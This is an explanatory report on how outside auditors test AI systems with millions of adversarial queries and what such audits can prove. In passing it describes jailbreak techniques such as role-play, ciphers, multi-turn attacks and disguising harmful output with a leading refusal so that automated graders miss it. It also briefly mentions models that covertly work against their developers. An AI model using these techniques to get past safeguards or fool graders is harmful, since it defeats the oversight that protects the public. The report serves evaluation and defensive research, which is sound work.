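# Testing AI models with millions of adversarial queries: what outside auditors can and cannot establish about prohibited content

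## What a large query audit is and what it is asked to prove

A generative AI model is a program that produces new text, images, audio or video in response to an input. Developers make one by training a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers called weights, on enormous collections of existing material. That material is so broad that a model can often produce harmful content, such as working instructions for a chemical weapon or sexual images of children. Here, prohibited content means any output that a law or the developer's policy forbids.

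In a large query audit, an outside auditor, who does not work for the developer, sends an AI model many adversarial queries (inputs written to elicit prohibited content despite the safeguards) and counts how often that content appears. Software can write most of the queries and grade most of the answers, so an audit can use millions of queries. Some developers, regulators and members of the public want to know only whether the model has ever produced the prohibited content. Most want an assurance that it won't, which is much harder to get from a count.

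### The model and the system around it

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token, picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The same query can therefore get a refusal on one try and prohibited content on the next, even though the model hasn't changed. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that a single sampled answer to that exact query contains prohibited content. Image generators work differently, but they too usually start from random numbers, so the same request gives a different picture each time.

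Developers shift these probabilities through refusal training, in which they train the model further on harmful requests and reward answers that decline. Afterwards, the model is likely to begin its answer with a refusal rather than a recipe, but the knowledge behind the recipe usually stays in its weights.

Nearly everyone who uses an AI model uses it through a system that also includes filters, standing instructions, account rules and an interface. If a user asks a chatbot how to synthesize a nerve agent and presents the request as a scene from a thriller, the request can fail at several points in that system.

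1. The account. A banned user gets no answer at all, and the developer may cap the number of queries per hour or reserve some functions for vetted customers.
2. The input filter. A separate program, called a classifier, scores the query for signs of a forbidden topic. If the score is too high, the query never reaches the model.
3. The standing instructions. The system places the developer's own text ahead of the user's, perhaps with an order to give no weapons chemistry even in fiction. This text blocks nothing by itself, but it makes a refusal more likely.
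4. The model. Here refusal training takes effect. The model produces a refusal, or a thriller scene without the chemistry, or the scene with it.
5. The output filter. Another classifier scores the answer, sometimes while the model is still producing it, and can cut it off partway.
6. Later review. Monitoring software may flag the exchange and lead staff to ban the account. That comes too late for this answer, though it stops the user's next query.

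Not every system has all six, and developers test some of them separately. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes classifiers that guard against requests about chemical and biological weapons, and a bounty program that pays outsiders for jailbreaks, techniques for getting past such safeguards. In February 2026 the company set a goal of developing an internal method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of bounty participants combined. It marked the goal complete in October, after comparing an automated attack system with bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers.

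A model and the system built around it can produce prohibited content at very different rates. Suppose the model alone gives the recipe in response to 1 in 100 queries, and an output filter misses 1 in 100 of those recipes. The system then produces the recipe 1 time in 10,000, but a business customer who reaches the same model through an interface without the filter gets it 1 time in 100. An audit result therefore applies only to the system that the auditor queried, not to other systems that use the same model.

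### The stages of an audit

The basic query audit needs only black-box access, which means the auditor can send inputs and see outputs but do nothing else. An auditor with only this access often can't tell whether a one-line refusal came from a filter or the model. The audit has four stages, and Google's *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI*, a guide for teams that test AI products, follows much the same order.

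The auditor first chooses the prohibited category. Google advises starting from the product's written policy and listing the ways the product could break it. A heading such as "chemical weapons" is too vague to test until someone decides whether it covers a general account of how nerve agents affect the body, or a recipe with one step missing.

For the next step, writing the queries, Google recommends writing a few dozen examples per category by hand and then using software to expand this "seed" set, varying length, vocabulary, phrasing and topic. Some queries are openly adversarial, while others look innocent but touch on a sensitive subject. Crude wording is a poor choice because filters are likely to catch it. Newer tools can also write the initial examples. Aymara AI, the tool used in *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025), generates test prompts tailored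 to the kind of evaluation its user specifies.

An audit's results depend on how the auditor chooses the queries. An ordinary test set imitates what users send, while an adversarial test set, as Google points out, favors inputs that could make the model fail. The share of queries that yield prohibited content is the violation rate. It can be interpreted only alongside the query distribution, which is the source the auditor drew the queries from and the probability of drawing each one. A violation rate of 2 percent on an adversarial set does not imply that 2 percent of real conversations, or even of real attacks, yield prohibited content.

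The auditor then grades the answers, and with a million of them, a classifier has to do most of the grading. Google warns that classifiers can be inaccurate on loosely defined categories such as hate speech, and recommends that human raters check the uncertain cases. But people with different backgrounds grade the same answer differently. An answer counts as a violation if it is graded as prohibited content at the end of this process.

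In the last stage, the auditor uses a count to draw a conclusion about the system. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built, and that a safety claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it."

### Four claims

Four different conclusions commonly pass for "the result" of an audit. Each demands more evidence than the one above it.

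1. The existence claim: the system has produced this content.
2. The rate claim: the system's violation rate on a named query distribution is below a stated figure.
3. The attacker claim: an attacker with a stated budget of time, money or queries is unlikely to succeed.
4. The impossibility claim: no input can produce the content.

These claims can be compared using *p*(*x*), the elicitation probability of a query *x*. A confirmed violation proves the existence claim and shows that *p*(*x*) is above zero for at least one *x*. The rate claim is about the average of *p*(*x*) over the query distribution. The attacker claim is about the worst queries that someone can find within the budget, because attackers look for queries where *p*(*x*) is high, adjust each attempt to the last answer, and can send a promising query repeatedly. The impossibility claim requires *p*(*x*) to be exactly zero for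 every *x*, including inputs that nobody will ever think of.

One violation refutes the impossibility claim but may not refute the rate claim, because one recipe in ten million queries is compatible with a very low rate.

A test can support a claim about a system's violation rate without supporting a claim about what attackers can do. Suppose an auditor's software generates a million queries about nerve agents, and no answer contains a recipe. Unknown to the auditor, the system has one weakness, which is that it always complies with requests written in a certain obscure cipher. The software uses that cipher on average once in ten million queries, so a run of a million will miss it about 90 percent of the time. If the auditor reports a violation rate below 1 in 100,000 on this distribution, the report is correct, because the true rate is 1 in 10 million. But an attacker who knows the cipher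 gets the recipe on the first try, so a claim that attackers cannot get one would be false.

Suppose the developer repairs the cipher weakness, and the only remaining failure is triggered by a meaningless fifty-token string that no known search method would find. The claim that an attacker could not find a violation is now true for any realistic budget, but the claim that the model cannot produce one is still false. The auditor's table would show a million queries and no violations both before and after the repair.

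*Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of evaluation methods, concludes that benchmarks, the field's standard test sets, often fail to establish the upper limit of what a model can do or to predict how it behaves in use.

Taken literally, the claim that a system cannot produce prohibited content is doubtful even before testing. A standard language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability above zero, so every text, including a prohibited recipe, has some chance of appearing. For a long and very unlikely text, that chance may have thousands of zeros after the decimal point. A developer can bring it to zero only by adding something, such as a rule that discards very unlikely tokens or a filter that blocks the finished text without fail. People who say that a system "cannot" produce something usually mean that the chance is too small to matter. This weaker claim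 is more sensible, but anyone making it needs to give a number for the chance and specify which inputs it covers.

### Sampling from 10^250 prompts

Programmers ran into this problem long ago. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) wrote that program testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to ...". He based this on an argument about a circuit, in a machine his university had bought, that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2^54 such multiplications, about 18 quadrillion. Each took some tens of microseconds, so testing them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. A tester who treats the circuit as a black box can only test a sample, and may miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that the only hope was to examine how the mechanism works inside. Whether an AI auditor can do the same with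 weights and records is a separate question.

The remark is a little too strong. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes two exceptions, both of which Dijkstra allowed for. If a function has a small, finite set of inputs, a tester can prove it correct by trying them all. Even when the inputs are endless, a test shows whether the function is correct for the inputs tested. This second exception is weaker for generative AI than for the multiplier. A working multiplier gives the same product every time, but a chatbot samples its answers, so one harmless answer to a query doesn't guarantee that the next answer to that query will be harmless.

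The first exception is out of reach here because there are too many possible prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 (10^5) tokens, there are (10^5)^50, or 10^250, possible prompts exactly 50 tokens long. A million queries would cover one part in 10^244 of them, and a billion would cover one part in 10^241. Real prompts can be far longer, and many systems also accept images and whole conversations.

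The figure rules out exhaustive testing but establishes little else, although people often treat it as decisive. Nearly all of those 10^250 strings are gibberish that no user would type. Among the rest, huge groups of similar requests get the same kind of response. If a system refuses a plain request for a recipe, it will probably refuse the same request with "please" added. The precision of a sample also depends little on what share of the whole it covers. A pollster who interviews a thousand people learns about as much about a country of 300 million as about one of 3 million, provided the thousand are chosen at random.

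Whether an audit finds failures depends on how they are distributed among the possible prompts. Suppose two systems each have the same 10^250 possible prompts. The first provides the recipe in response to one in five plain English requests, so a dozen such requests have a 93 percent chance of exposing the failure. The second fails on every prompt that opens with one particular run of ten tokens. That makes 10^200 failing prompts, but they are only one part in 10^50 of the whole, so a random sample has practically no chance of hitting one. Anyone who learns the ten tokens can still get the recipe at will. The size of the input space doesn't help tell these systems apart, so the auditor has to know, or guess, where failures tend to occur and direct the queries there.

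### Who tests now, and what they are asked for

OpenAI describes three forms of outside work on its models: independent evaluations in risk areas such as biosecurity and cybersecurity, reviews of its own testing methods, and probing by subject experts. Query testing is one tool within this work, which covers more than counting prohibited outputs. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reported for NPR in September that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding such work amid questions about the state of the science and the field's independence.

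In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, had begun to receive employee-like access, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic wants outside evaluators because it can't show the public everything, since some of the information would help attackers or competitors. OpenAI followed in November with "embedded assessors" from four organizations. Researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the access much narrower than the company had promised. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation.

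Part of the demand for these audits comes from political pressure. On September 29, 2026, the heads of six AI companies joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and a board committee that oversees all three. The controls are to cover biological and chemical threats, among other risks. The companies have agreed to hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The pledges are voluntary,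 and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

An Illinois statute signed in July will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits starting January 1, 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must already give qualified outside evaluators adequate access, information and time. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits.

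Auditors may struggle to meet this demand. No standard defines a rigorous audit, and qualified people are scarce, Krywko reported in September in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Safety testing also depends on companies choosing to work with outside evaluators, as Axios noted in July in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). A large query audit needs a lot of cooperation. If a developer limited an auditor's account to one query per second, a million queries would take nearly twelve days. Critics also doubt that the testers are independent. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of the leading evaluation groups share staff and funders with the industry and with charities of the effective altruism movement, which has long funded work on AI risk.

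There is less agreement on what these auditors should certify. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's stated safety claims. The proposal addresses models that covertly work against their developers, but it also suits prohibited content well if the developer's claim is precise enough to be falsified. The accord's test, whether controls are working, is looser. A developer could take it to mean a low violation rate on some set of queries, while a security official might expect that a capable attacker will fail. Lawmakers who ask that a model "cannot" generate abuse imagery are, at least on paper, asking for the impossibility claim.

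## How the queries are generated and how much they cover

An auditor who needs millions of queries will soon run out of ready-made ones. *Model Evaluation for Responsible AI*, a personal project that tests models every week, samples from a collection of 37 safety benchmarks that together hold 29,362 prompts. An audit of five million queries needs about 170 times as many. The auditor can get the rest by multiplying templates, having another model write queries, running an automated search or recruiting people to attack the system. Each method finds some kinds of failure easily but almost never finds others.

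### Fixed benchmarks

A benchmark gives every model the same fixed list of queries, so testers can compare models and recheck a model after an update. Experts can also put a lot of knowledge into a short list. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) contains 500 expert-written adversarial prompts on national security and public safety, each with its own scoring rubric.

Fixed lists of prompts can become less useful once they are public, because the prompts can end up in training data and a model may learn to refuse those particular wordings. Stanford AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team* describes a list of 995 prompts from conversations in which people tried to break a model, and marks it as saturated, meaning that models score too well for the test to tell them apart. Gray Swan, an AI security company, publishes a record of its safety tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, but keeps the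 benchmark items private so that they stay out of training data. Many other lists go unused. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which testers had used only 12 on leading models by March 2024.

*Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduced a fixed test, the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, on December 1. The index combines five evaluations and listed 56 models at launch. Four evaluations are public, including a version of FORTRESS. The company, which publishes comparisons of AI models, built the fifth to check whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. It plans to add more sophisticated techniques later, so for now a high score means that a model resists common attacks. The index covers offensive hacking, self-harm, child safety and weapons such as chemical and biological ones.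 It leaves non-consensual sexual imagery for a future version. Artificial Analysis queries closed models through their developers' interfaces but runs open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, without safety classifiers. A motivated attacker could run them the same way, but as a result the index compares some models that have added safeguards with others that have none.

Most lists of test queries contain what their writers imagine attackers will ask. Arena, a platform where users compare models, instead started from real conversations when it built a safety ranking for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. According to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, Arena searched 180,000 conversations and picked out 735 requests that a model should refuse, involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. These requests all came from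 Arena's users, who may not have included any serious attackers.

### Templates, machine-written queries, searches and crowds

The easiest way to multiply a list of requests is to disguise each one in many ways. MLCommons, an industry consortium, does this in its jailbreak benchmark with an "attack generator", which rewrites each base prompt using techniques such as role-play, misdirection and a change of language. The results fill a table organized by hazard category and attack type. With 100 disguises and 100 languages, 500 requests become five million queries. Such templates help auditors learn which disguises work, because they can compare the same request with and without each one, but they can't reveal a disguise that the auditors didn't include. Ten thousand versions of one request also tend to succeed or fail together, so they carry less information than ten thousand separate requests.

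A language model can write more varied queries from the text of a policy alone. In *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models*, a tool turned each of ten policies into 25 prompts. Producing 500,000 per policy would take only more computing, but keeping them varied is harder. The five sample prompts for the misinformation policy are all polite questions about a famous false belief, such as that the moon landing was faked or that the Earth is flat. Instructions to the writing model can also exclude whole types of attack. For the policy on sexual content, the instructions ruled out fictional or narrative prompts, which would exclude most requests disguised as stories. A writing model that has been trained to refuse harmful requests may also decline to write the worst queries.

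An automated search sends a batch of queries, scores how close each answer came to prohibited content, then alters the most promising queries and sends them again. This can find a narrow weakness that random sampling would almost never hit. It works best when the answers vary, because a one-line refusal gives the program little information for choosing the next queries. It also tends to keep trying queries similar to its first successes and neglect the rest.

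Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, counts a whole adaptive search campaign as one trial, because each query depends on the answers before it. A second trial requires starting from scratch with a different operator or random seed. By this count, an audit that sends five million queries in campaigns of 1,000 each has run 5,000 trials.

Human contributors bring ideas that no template or search program contains. After one red-teaming competition, in which participants attacked AI models to test them, NIST, the US standards agency, concluded that such events help evaluators understand what dedicated adversaries can find, particularly against models that already withstand known, fixed attacks. Attacks that beat the more resistant models were especially likely to work on less resistant ones too, but the reverse did not hold. An auditor who collects attacks on a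 less resistant model may therefore learn little about a more resistant one.

Crowds can also produce millions of queries. For a contest that ran from November 16 to 27, 2026, Gray Swan lists 5.7 million attempts by 4,508 people, compared with the 1.8 million that Gray Swan (2025) reported for an earlier contest. The contestants succeeded 157,308 times, or in 2.8 percent of attempts. But only 1,179 of them broke any model, an average of 133 breaks per successful person. Many of those breaks probably reused one trick on another model or task. Prizes reward whatever works, so contestants have little reason to spread their attempts evenly, and they make no attempts in languages that none of them speaks.

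### What a test can leave out

Whatever method they use, auditors also have to choose the conditions under which the system receives a query. The table below lists a modest number of possible values for each condition and multiplies these counts to give the number of combinations. The counts are illustrative, and a real system would allow many more values.

| Dimension | Example values | Number of values | Combinations so far |
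|---|---|---|---|
| Language | English, Hindi, Swahili | 20 | 20 |
| Conversation length | one message, a few, dozens, hundreds | 4 | 80 |
| Images and audio | neither, an image, a recording | 3 | 240 |
| Attached files | none, document, spreadsheet, code | 4 | 960 |
| Developer instructions | none, or those of four typical products | 5 | 4,800 |
| Tools | none, web search, running code, both | 4 | 19,200 |
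| Sampling settings | low, default or high randomness | 3 | 57,600 |
| Prohibited topic | steps in making a weapon, types of fraud | 50 | 2,880,000 |
| Attack family | role-play, misdirection, encoding | 10 | 28,800,000 |

Even if no two of the five million queries fell in the same cell, about 83 percent of the 28.8 million cells would stay empty.

The problem is smaller than this arithmetic suggests for an auditor who varies all nine dimensions, because few failures depend on all of them at once. If a failure depends only on topic and language, the auditor has just 1,000 pairs to cover, and five million evenly spread queries would test each pair 5,000 times. Even a failure that requires a particular topic, language, kind of file and set of tools would have about 300 chances to appear.

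The greater danger is that an auditor leaves out a dimension. A test that uses only single text messages in English and default settings covers one of the 57,600 combinations in the first seven rows, however many queries it contains. Such narrow tests are common. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* notes that most existing tools center on English and that the vast majority of more than 200 known safety evaluations cover only text.

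Auditors also have to decide how often to repeat a query. Arena ran each of its 735 requests five times on 15 open-weight models. 凤凰网科技 reports that, on average, the models complied in about 15 percent of runs, but 28.8 percent of requests succeeded at least once in five tries. For MiniMax M3.1 Flash, the most compliant model, the figures were 44.2 and 68.3 percent. If every request had the same chance of succeeding on that model, about 95 percent would have succeeded at least once in five independent tries. The actual share was lower, probably because some requests nearly always work on it and others nearly never do. After a few repeats, then, an auditor will probably learn more from a new request than from another try at an old one.

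### Measuring coverage

One simple way to measure coverage is to sort the queries into a grid and calculate the share of cells that contain some minimum number of them. An auditor might use a grid of topics by styles, much as MLCommons uses hazards and attack types. The grid makes it easy to see which listed combinations lack queries, but a test can fill every cell and still miss an attack in a style the designers didn't list.

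Embeddings let an auditor compare queries without fixed categories. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a trained model computes for a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The auditor can treat each list as a point in space and measure how far apart two queries, or two sets of queries, lie. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two lists *u* and *v*, which is *u·v* / (|*u*| |*v*|). It equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction and is near 0 when the texts have little in common.

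Kaur used embeddings to compare AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used sets of 520 and 400 adversarial prompts, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The benchmark prompts had a similarity of 0.19 to one another and 0.055 to the real queries. A cruder method, which compares the words that texts share and gives rare words more weight, produced 0.18 and 0.057. Depending on the method, the benchmark prompts resemble one another 3.1 to 3.5 times as much as they resemble ordinary queries.

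Kaur also measured the distance between whole sets of queries and concluded that the two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, sample a narrow, partly redundant region of possible attacks. The evidence for redundancy is mixed, because the benchmarks are about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as they are from ordinary queries (0.014 to 0.020). These distances would also fit two separate narrow regions.

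An adversarial test set is supposed to differ from ordinary use, so the gap is not in itself a fault. Kaur stresses that the gap also does not show how far the benchmarks are from real attacks, because a benchmark could be far from everyday use but close to what attackers send. Measuring the distance from real attacks would take a large collection of real attack traffic. Kaur knew of no public one and thinks building it should come before enlarging the existing benchmarks. Arena's 735 requests are a small step toward such a collection.

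Another weakness of embeddings as a measure of coverage is that they represent a query's wording, not the system's response to it. A request in cipher may have a very different embedding from its plain English version, although both are requests for the same thing. The system can also refuse one query and provide a recipe in response to another with a nearly identical embedding.

### Estimating what the same source would still find

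Software testers have a measure based on a test's results instead of its inputs. In automated testing called fuzzing, they feed a program huge numbers of machine-made inputs, sometimes for weeks, and need to know how likely the next input is to reveal something new. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) adapts a way to estimate this from ecology. An ecologist who has caught thousands of insects in a rainforest wants to know the chance that the next one will belong to a species not yet in the collection. If many species have turned up only once, others are probably still missing. In an audit, a query corresponds to a caught insect and a type of failure to a species.

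The formula is called the Good–Turing estimator. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces it to Alan Turing and I. J. Good's work on breaking German naval codes in the Second World War. In its simplest form it is

*U* ≈ *f*₁ / *n*

where *n* is the number of queries, *f*₁ is the number of failure types that appeared exactly once, and *U* is the probability that the next query reveals a type not seen before. Suppose that an auditor sends five million queries and sees 12 failure types exactly once each. Then *U* is about 12 in 5,000,000, or 1 in 417,000. Another million queries from the same source would reveal two or so new types on average. Failure types that appeared twice or more don't enter the calculation.

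This works because, if the queries are independent draws from an unchanging source, the next query has nearly the same chance of revealing a new failure type as a query picked at random from the five million and treated as the last. The picked query would have revealed a new type only if its failure type appeared nowhere else in the test, which is true of 12 of the five million queries.

The estimate depends on how finely the auditor sorts failures. An auditor who treats each style of recipe as a separate type will count more types that appear only once than an auditor who sorts only by topic. The formula also doesn't measure how many types are missing or how serious they are. A value of 1 in 417,000 could come from one missing type or from a thousand much rarer ones, and any of these could be the nerve agent recipe.

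If the test found no violations, *f*₁ is zero and so is the estimate, which is too optimistic. Fuzzers avoid this by counting something more common than bugs, such as the parts of a program that each input activates. A first bug also counts as something new, so the chance of seeing anything new is an upper limit on the chance of a first bug. An auditor with black-box access can't see which parts of a system are active, but could sort the answers into kinds, such as flat refusals, harmless summaries and partial instructions, and treat a first violation as a new kind.

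The estimate is inflated when one input reveals several new things at once. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which the hundredth run of a program enters an unexplored region. The number of program parts seen exactly once jumps to 1,021, so the formula gives a probability of 10.21, which is impossible. The paper instead counts the runs that contain at least one such part, which gives 3 in 100. On eight real programs, the median error of this estimator was a fifth of Good–Turing's. In the audit example, if the 12 one-time failure types came from only nine queries, this method would give 9 in five million.

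Neither version applies to queries from a different source. If the five million queries came from English templates, the estimate covers only further queries from those templates. A cipher weakness like the one described earlier would not change the estimate, however long the test ran, because the templates never use the cipher.

In an automated search, the source of the queries changes even within one test. When the program finds a promising query, it sends more like it, so the chance of hitting certain failures rises as the search goes on, and an estimate based on the earlier queries is too low. Böhme's 2018 experiments seemed reassuring on this point. Over a combined 8.2 months of fuzzing six programs with a feedback-guided tool, the estimates had fairly low bias and improved as the number of inputs grew.

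Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that the standard estimators substantially understate the risk in feedback-guided searches. An engineer who stops when the estimate looks low enough might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach that level of risk. Their paper is a safer guide than the earlier work because it analyzes this bias directly and proposes estimators to correct it. An auditor can also use a search to find failures and a separate sample from a fixed source to estimate the risk.

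### Cost and permission

The price of an audit depends heavily on which dimensions it covers. If a single exchange uses 1,000 tokens and the developer charges $5 per million tokens, five million exchanges cost $25,000 before grading. Testing with conversations of 50 exchanges costs far more, because the system usually has to process the earlier text again at every turn. Each conversation then uses about 1.3 million tokens, and five million conversations cost about $32 million. Discounts for repeated text would lower the bill, but the difference helps explain why auditors favor single messages.

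A large budget doesn't guarantee that an audit will find what an attacker could. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organization FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It reported that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts.

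The developer's own defenses can also limit which questions go into a test. Kaur describes a 2,100-question subset of SafetyBench, a Chinese and English multiple-choice test. To get past commercial systems' filters and rate limits, its makers removed questions with highly sensitive keywords and kept only 300 in each of seven categories.

Outsiders have faced legal obstacles too. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent evaluation of most sensitive flaws. Companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal, and researchers feared lawsuits. The paper also reports, from informal discussions with colleagues, that researchers may limit their coverage by choosing milder attacks, or by testing text instead of images and tool use, because those are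 less likely to get them into trouble. The companies' research access programs were a poor substitute for independent access, since admission could depend on connections.

Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two protections for good-faith researchers. A legal safe harbor would protect them from lawsuits if they followed agreed rules for disclosing flaws, and a technical safe harbor would protect their accounts from suspension. Companies could let universities or nonprofits decide who qualifies, or give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal.

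Since then, companies have given outside testers more access, through invitations and through contests the companies support. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) cites Anthropic's statement that outside evaluators get access with "zero-data-retention settings", which prevent the company from storing the content of their tests. It also records that the UK AI Security Institute received an early snapshot of a model. People without an invitation can test models with permission by entering public contests. Gray Swan's *Latest News* announced a $300,000 challenge in October 2026, and leading AI labs contributed to the prizes.

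A researcher who opens an ordinary account and sends it a million requests for weapons recipes has neither kind of permission. A ban would end the test early. If the developer instead flagged the account and made the system stricter toward it, the researcher might mistake the later refusals for evidence of how the system treats other users.

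## How answers are graded and what a confirmed violation proves

Grading the answers to five million queries at 30 seconds each would take one person about 42,000 hours, or 21 years of full-time work, so software has to do nearly all of the grading. The software misses some prohibited content and flags some harmless answers. An auditor who doesn't know how often each error happens can't turn a count of flags into a violation rate.

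### How a grader works

Most automated graders are themselves language models. An auditor can give a general chat model the written policy, the query and the answer, and ask whether the answer breaks the policy. The auditor can then change the policy just by editing the text. Alternatively, the auditor can train a classifier on thousands of answers that people have labeled as prohibited or harmless. The classifier flags answers that score above a cutoff the auditor chooses. A lower cutoff catches more violations but also flags more harmless answers. Some auditors combine several graders, for example by majority vote.

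People can check the flagged answers one by one, but finding violations the grader missed is much harder. If it missed ten among five million answers, someone who reads 10,000 unflagged answers at random has only a 2 percent chance of finding one. Auditors can improve their odds by reading the answers that scored just below the cutoff. They can also mix in known violations, perhaps taken from a model without refusal training, and measure what share the grader flags. That share will be too high if the planted violations are more blatant than those the audited system would produce.

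### Sensitivity, specificity and false alarms

A grader's sensitivity is the share of real violations it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless answers it passes. The table below assumes a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 99.9 percent, so the grader wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless answers (its false-alarm rate).

| Real violations among 5 million answers | Violations flagged | Harmless answers flagged | Share of flags that are real |
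|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5,000 | 0% |
| 50 | 40 | 5,000 | 0.8% |
| 5,000 | 4,000 | 4,995 | 44% |
| 500,000 | 400,000 | 4,500 | 99% |

Even a system that never produced prohibited content would leave the auditor with about 5,000 flags. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take one person ten weeks.

The last column shows the grader's precision, which researchers often report in place of specificity. Precision depends on how common violations are. This grader has a precision of 99 percent on a test set where one answer in ten is a violation, but below 1 percent in an audit with 50 violations in five million answers. High precision on a test set full of successful attacks is therefore a poor predictor of how many false alarms an auditor will get from a well-protected system.

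### How accurate graders are on adversarial answers

Graders measured recently are much less accurate than the one in the table. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that its ensemble missed 16.4 percent of hazardous answers and flagged 37.9 percent of safe ones. MLCommons, which deliberately favored false alarms over misses, found this the best balance among the ensembles it tried. At that false-alarm rate, five million harmless answers would produce 1.9 million flags, far too many for people to review. MLCommons attributes the errors to the odd formats, such as code or stories, that adversarial queries often produce. Trained human annotators also find answers in these formats hard to grade.

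Different graders can also grade the same answers very differently. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared a trained classifier with three prompted chat models. The classifier caught 97.4 percent of violations, while the chat models caught between 6 and 65 percent. Precision differed much less, at 83.5 percent for the classifier and 81 to 94 percent for the chat models. By these figures, the classifier would report at least 15 times as many violations as the least sensitive chat model.

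Gao also left harmful text unchanged and put harmless framing around it. This reversed the chat models' verdicts 57 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model. Much of the effect came from adding a single sentence of refusal at the start. An audited model that opens with a refusal and then gives the instructions anyway could fool a grader in the same way, even if nobody planned it.

*MultiBreak* (2026), which tests models with jailbreaks spread over several messages, found a similar contrast when people checked a sample of the grades. Llama Guard, a trained classifier, flagged many harmless answers. GPT-4.1-mini, a prompted chat model, flagged far fewer, but its grades matched the human ones less often overall. GPT-4.1-mini is a small model from 2025, and a stronger one may grade better. An auditor would need to check this, especially since MLCommons was still reporting large errors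 in October 2026.

Comparing only the totals from human and automated grading can hide errors. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) compared human grades with those of GPT-4o on 300 answers in ten languages. People marked 136 answers unsafe and GPT-4o marked 150, which the paper calls closely consistent. But the totals would be the same if GPT-4o had missed 50 of the 136 and wrongly flagged 64 others. In a larger set of answers, GPT-4o graded 94 of 311 Swahili answers as "invalid", meaning neither safe nor unsafe, and none of the English ones. An auditor who excluded invalid answers would be assessing safety in Swahili from only 217 of the 311 answers.

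*Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) describes a better design. It compares graders' verdicts with reference labels based on a written policy, using 8,877 Chinese-language adversarial queries made with 21 attack methods, and records misses and false alarms separately.

### Correcting the count

An auditor who knows a grader's error rates can correct for them. If *v* is the true violation rate, the share of answers that the grader flags is

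*a* = *v* × *Se* + (1 − *v*) × (1 − *Sp*)

where *Se* is sensitivity and *Sp* is specificity. The first term counts real violations and the second counts false alarms. Solving for *v* gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

*v* = (*a* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

Suppose the grader in the table flags 15,000 of five million answers, or 0.3 percent. Then *v* is (0.003 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.999 − 1), which is 0.0025, or about 12,500 violations. The grader caught about 10,000 of them, and the other 5,000 flags were false alarms.

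When violations are rare, the corrected estimate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If that rate were 0.2 percent instead of 0.1, the estimate would fall from 12,500 violations to about 6,300, and at 0.3 percent it would be zero. To measure a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent to within about a fifth, an auditor needs about 100,000 answers that people have confirmed as harmless. The formula can also give a negative violation rate. If the example had only 4,000 flags, fewer than the expected number of false alarms, the result would be −0.025 percent, a sign that the assumed error rates are wrong for this audit.

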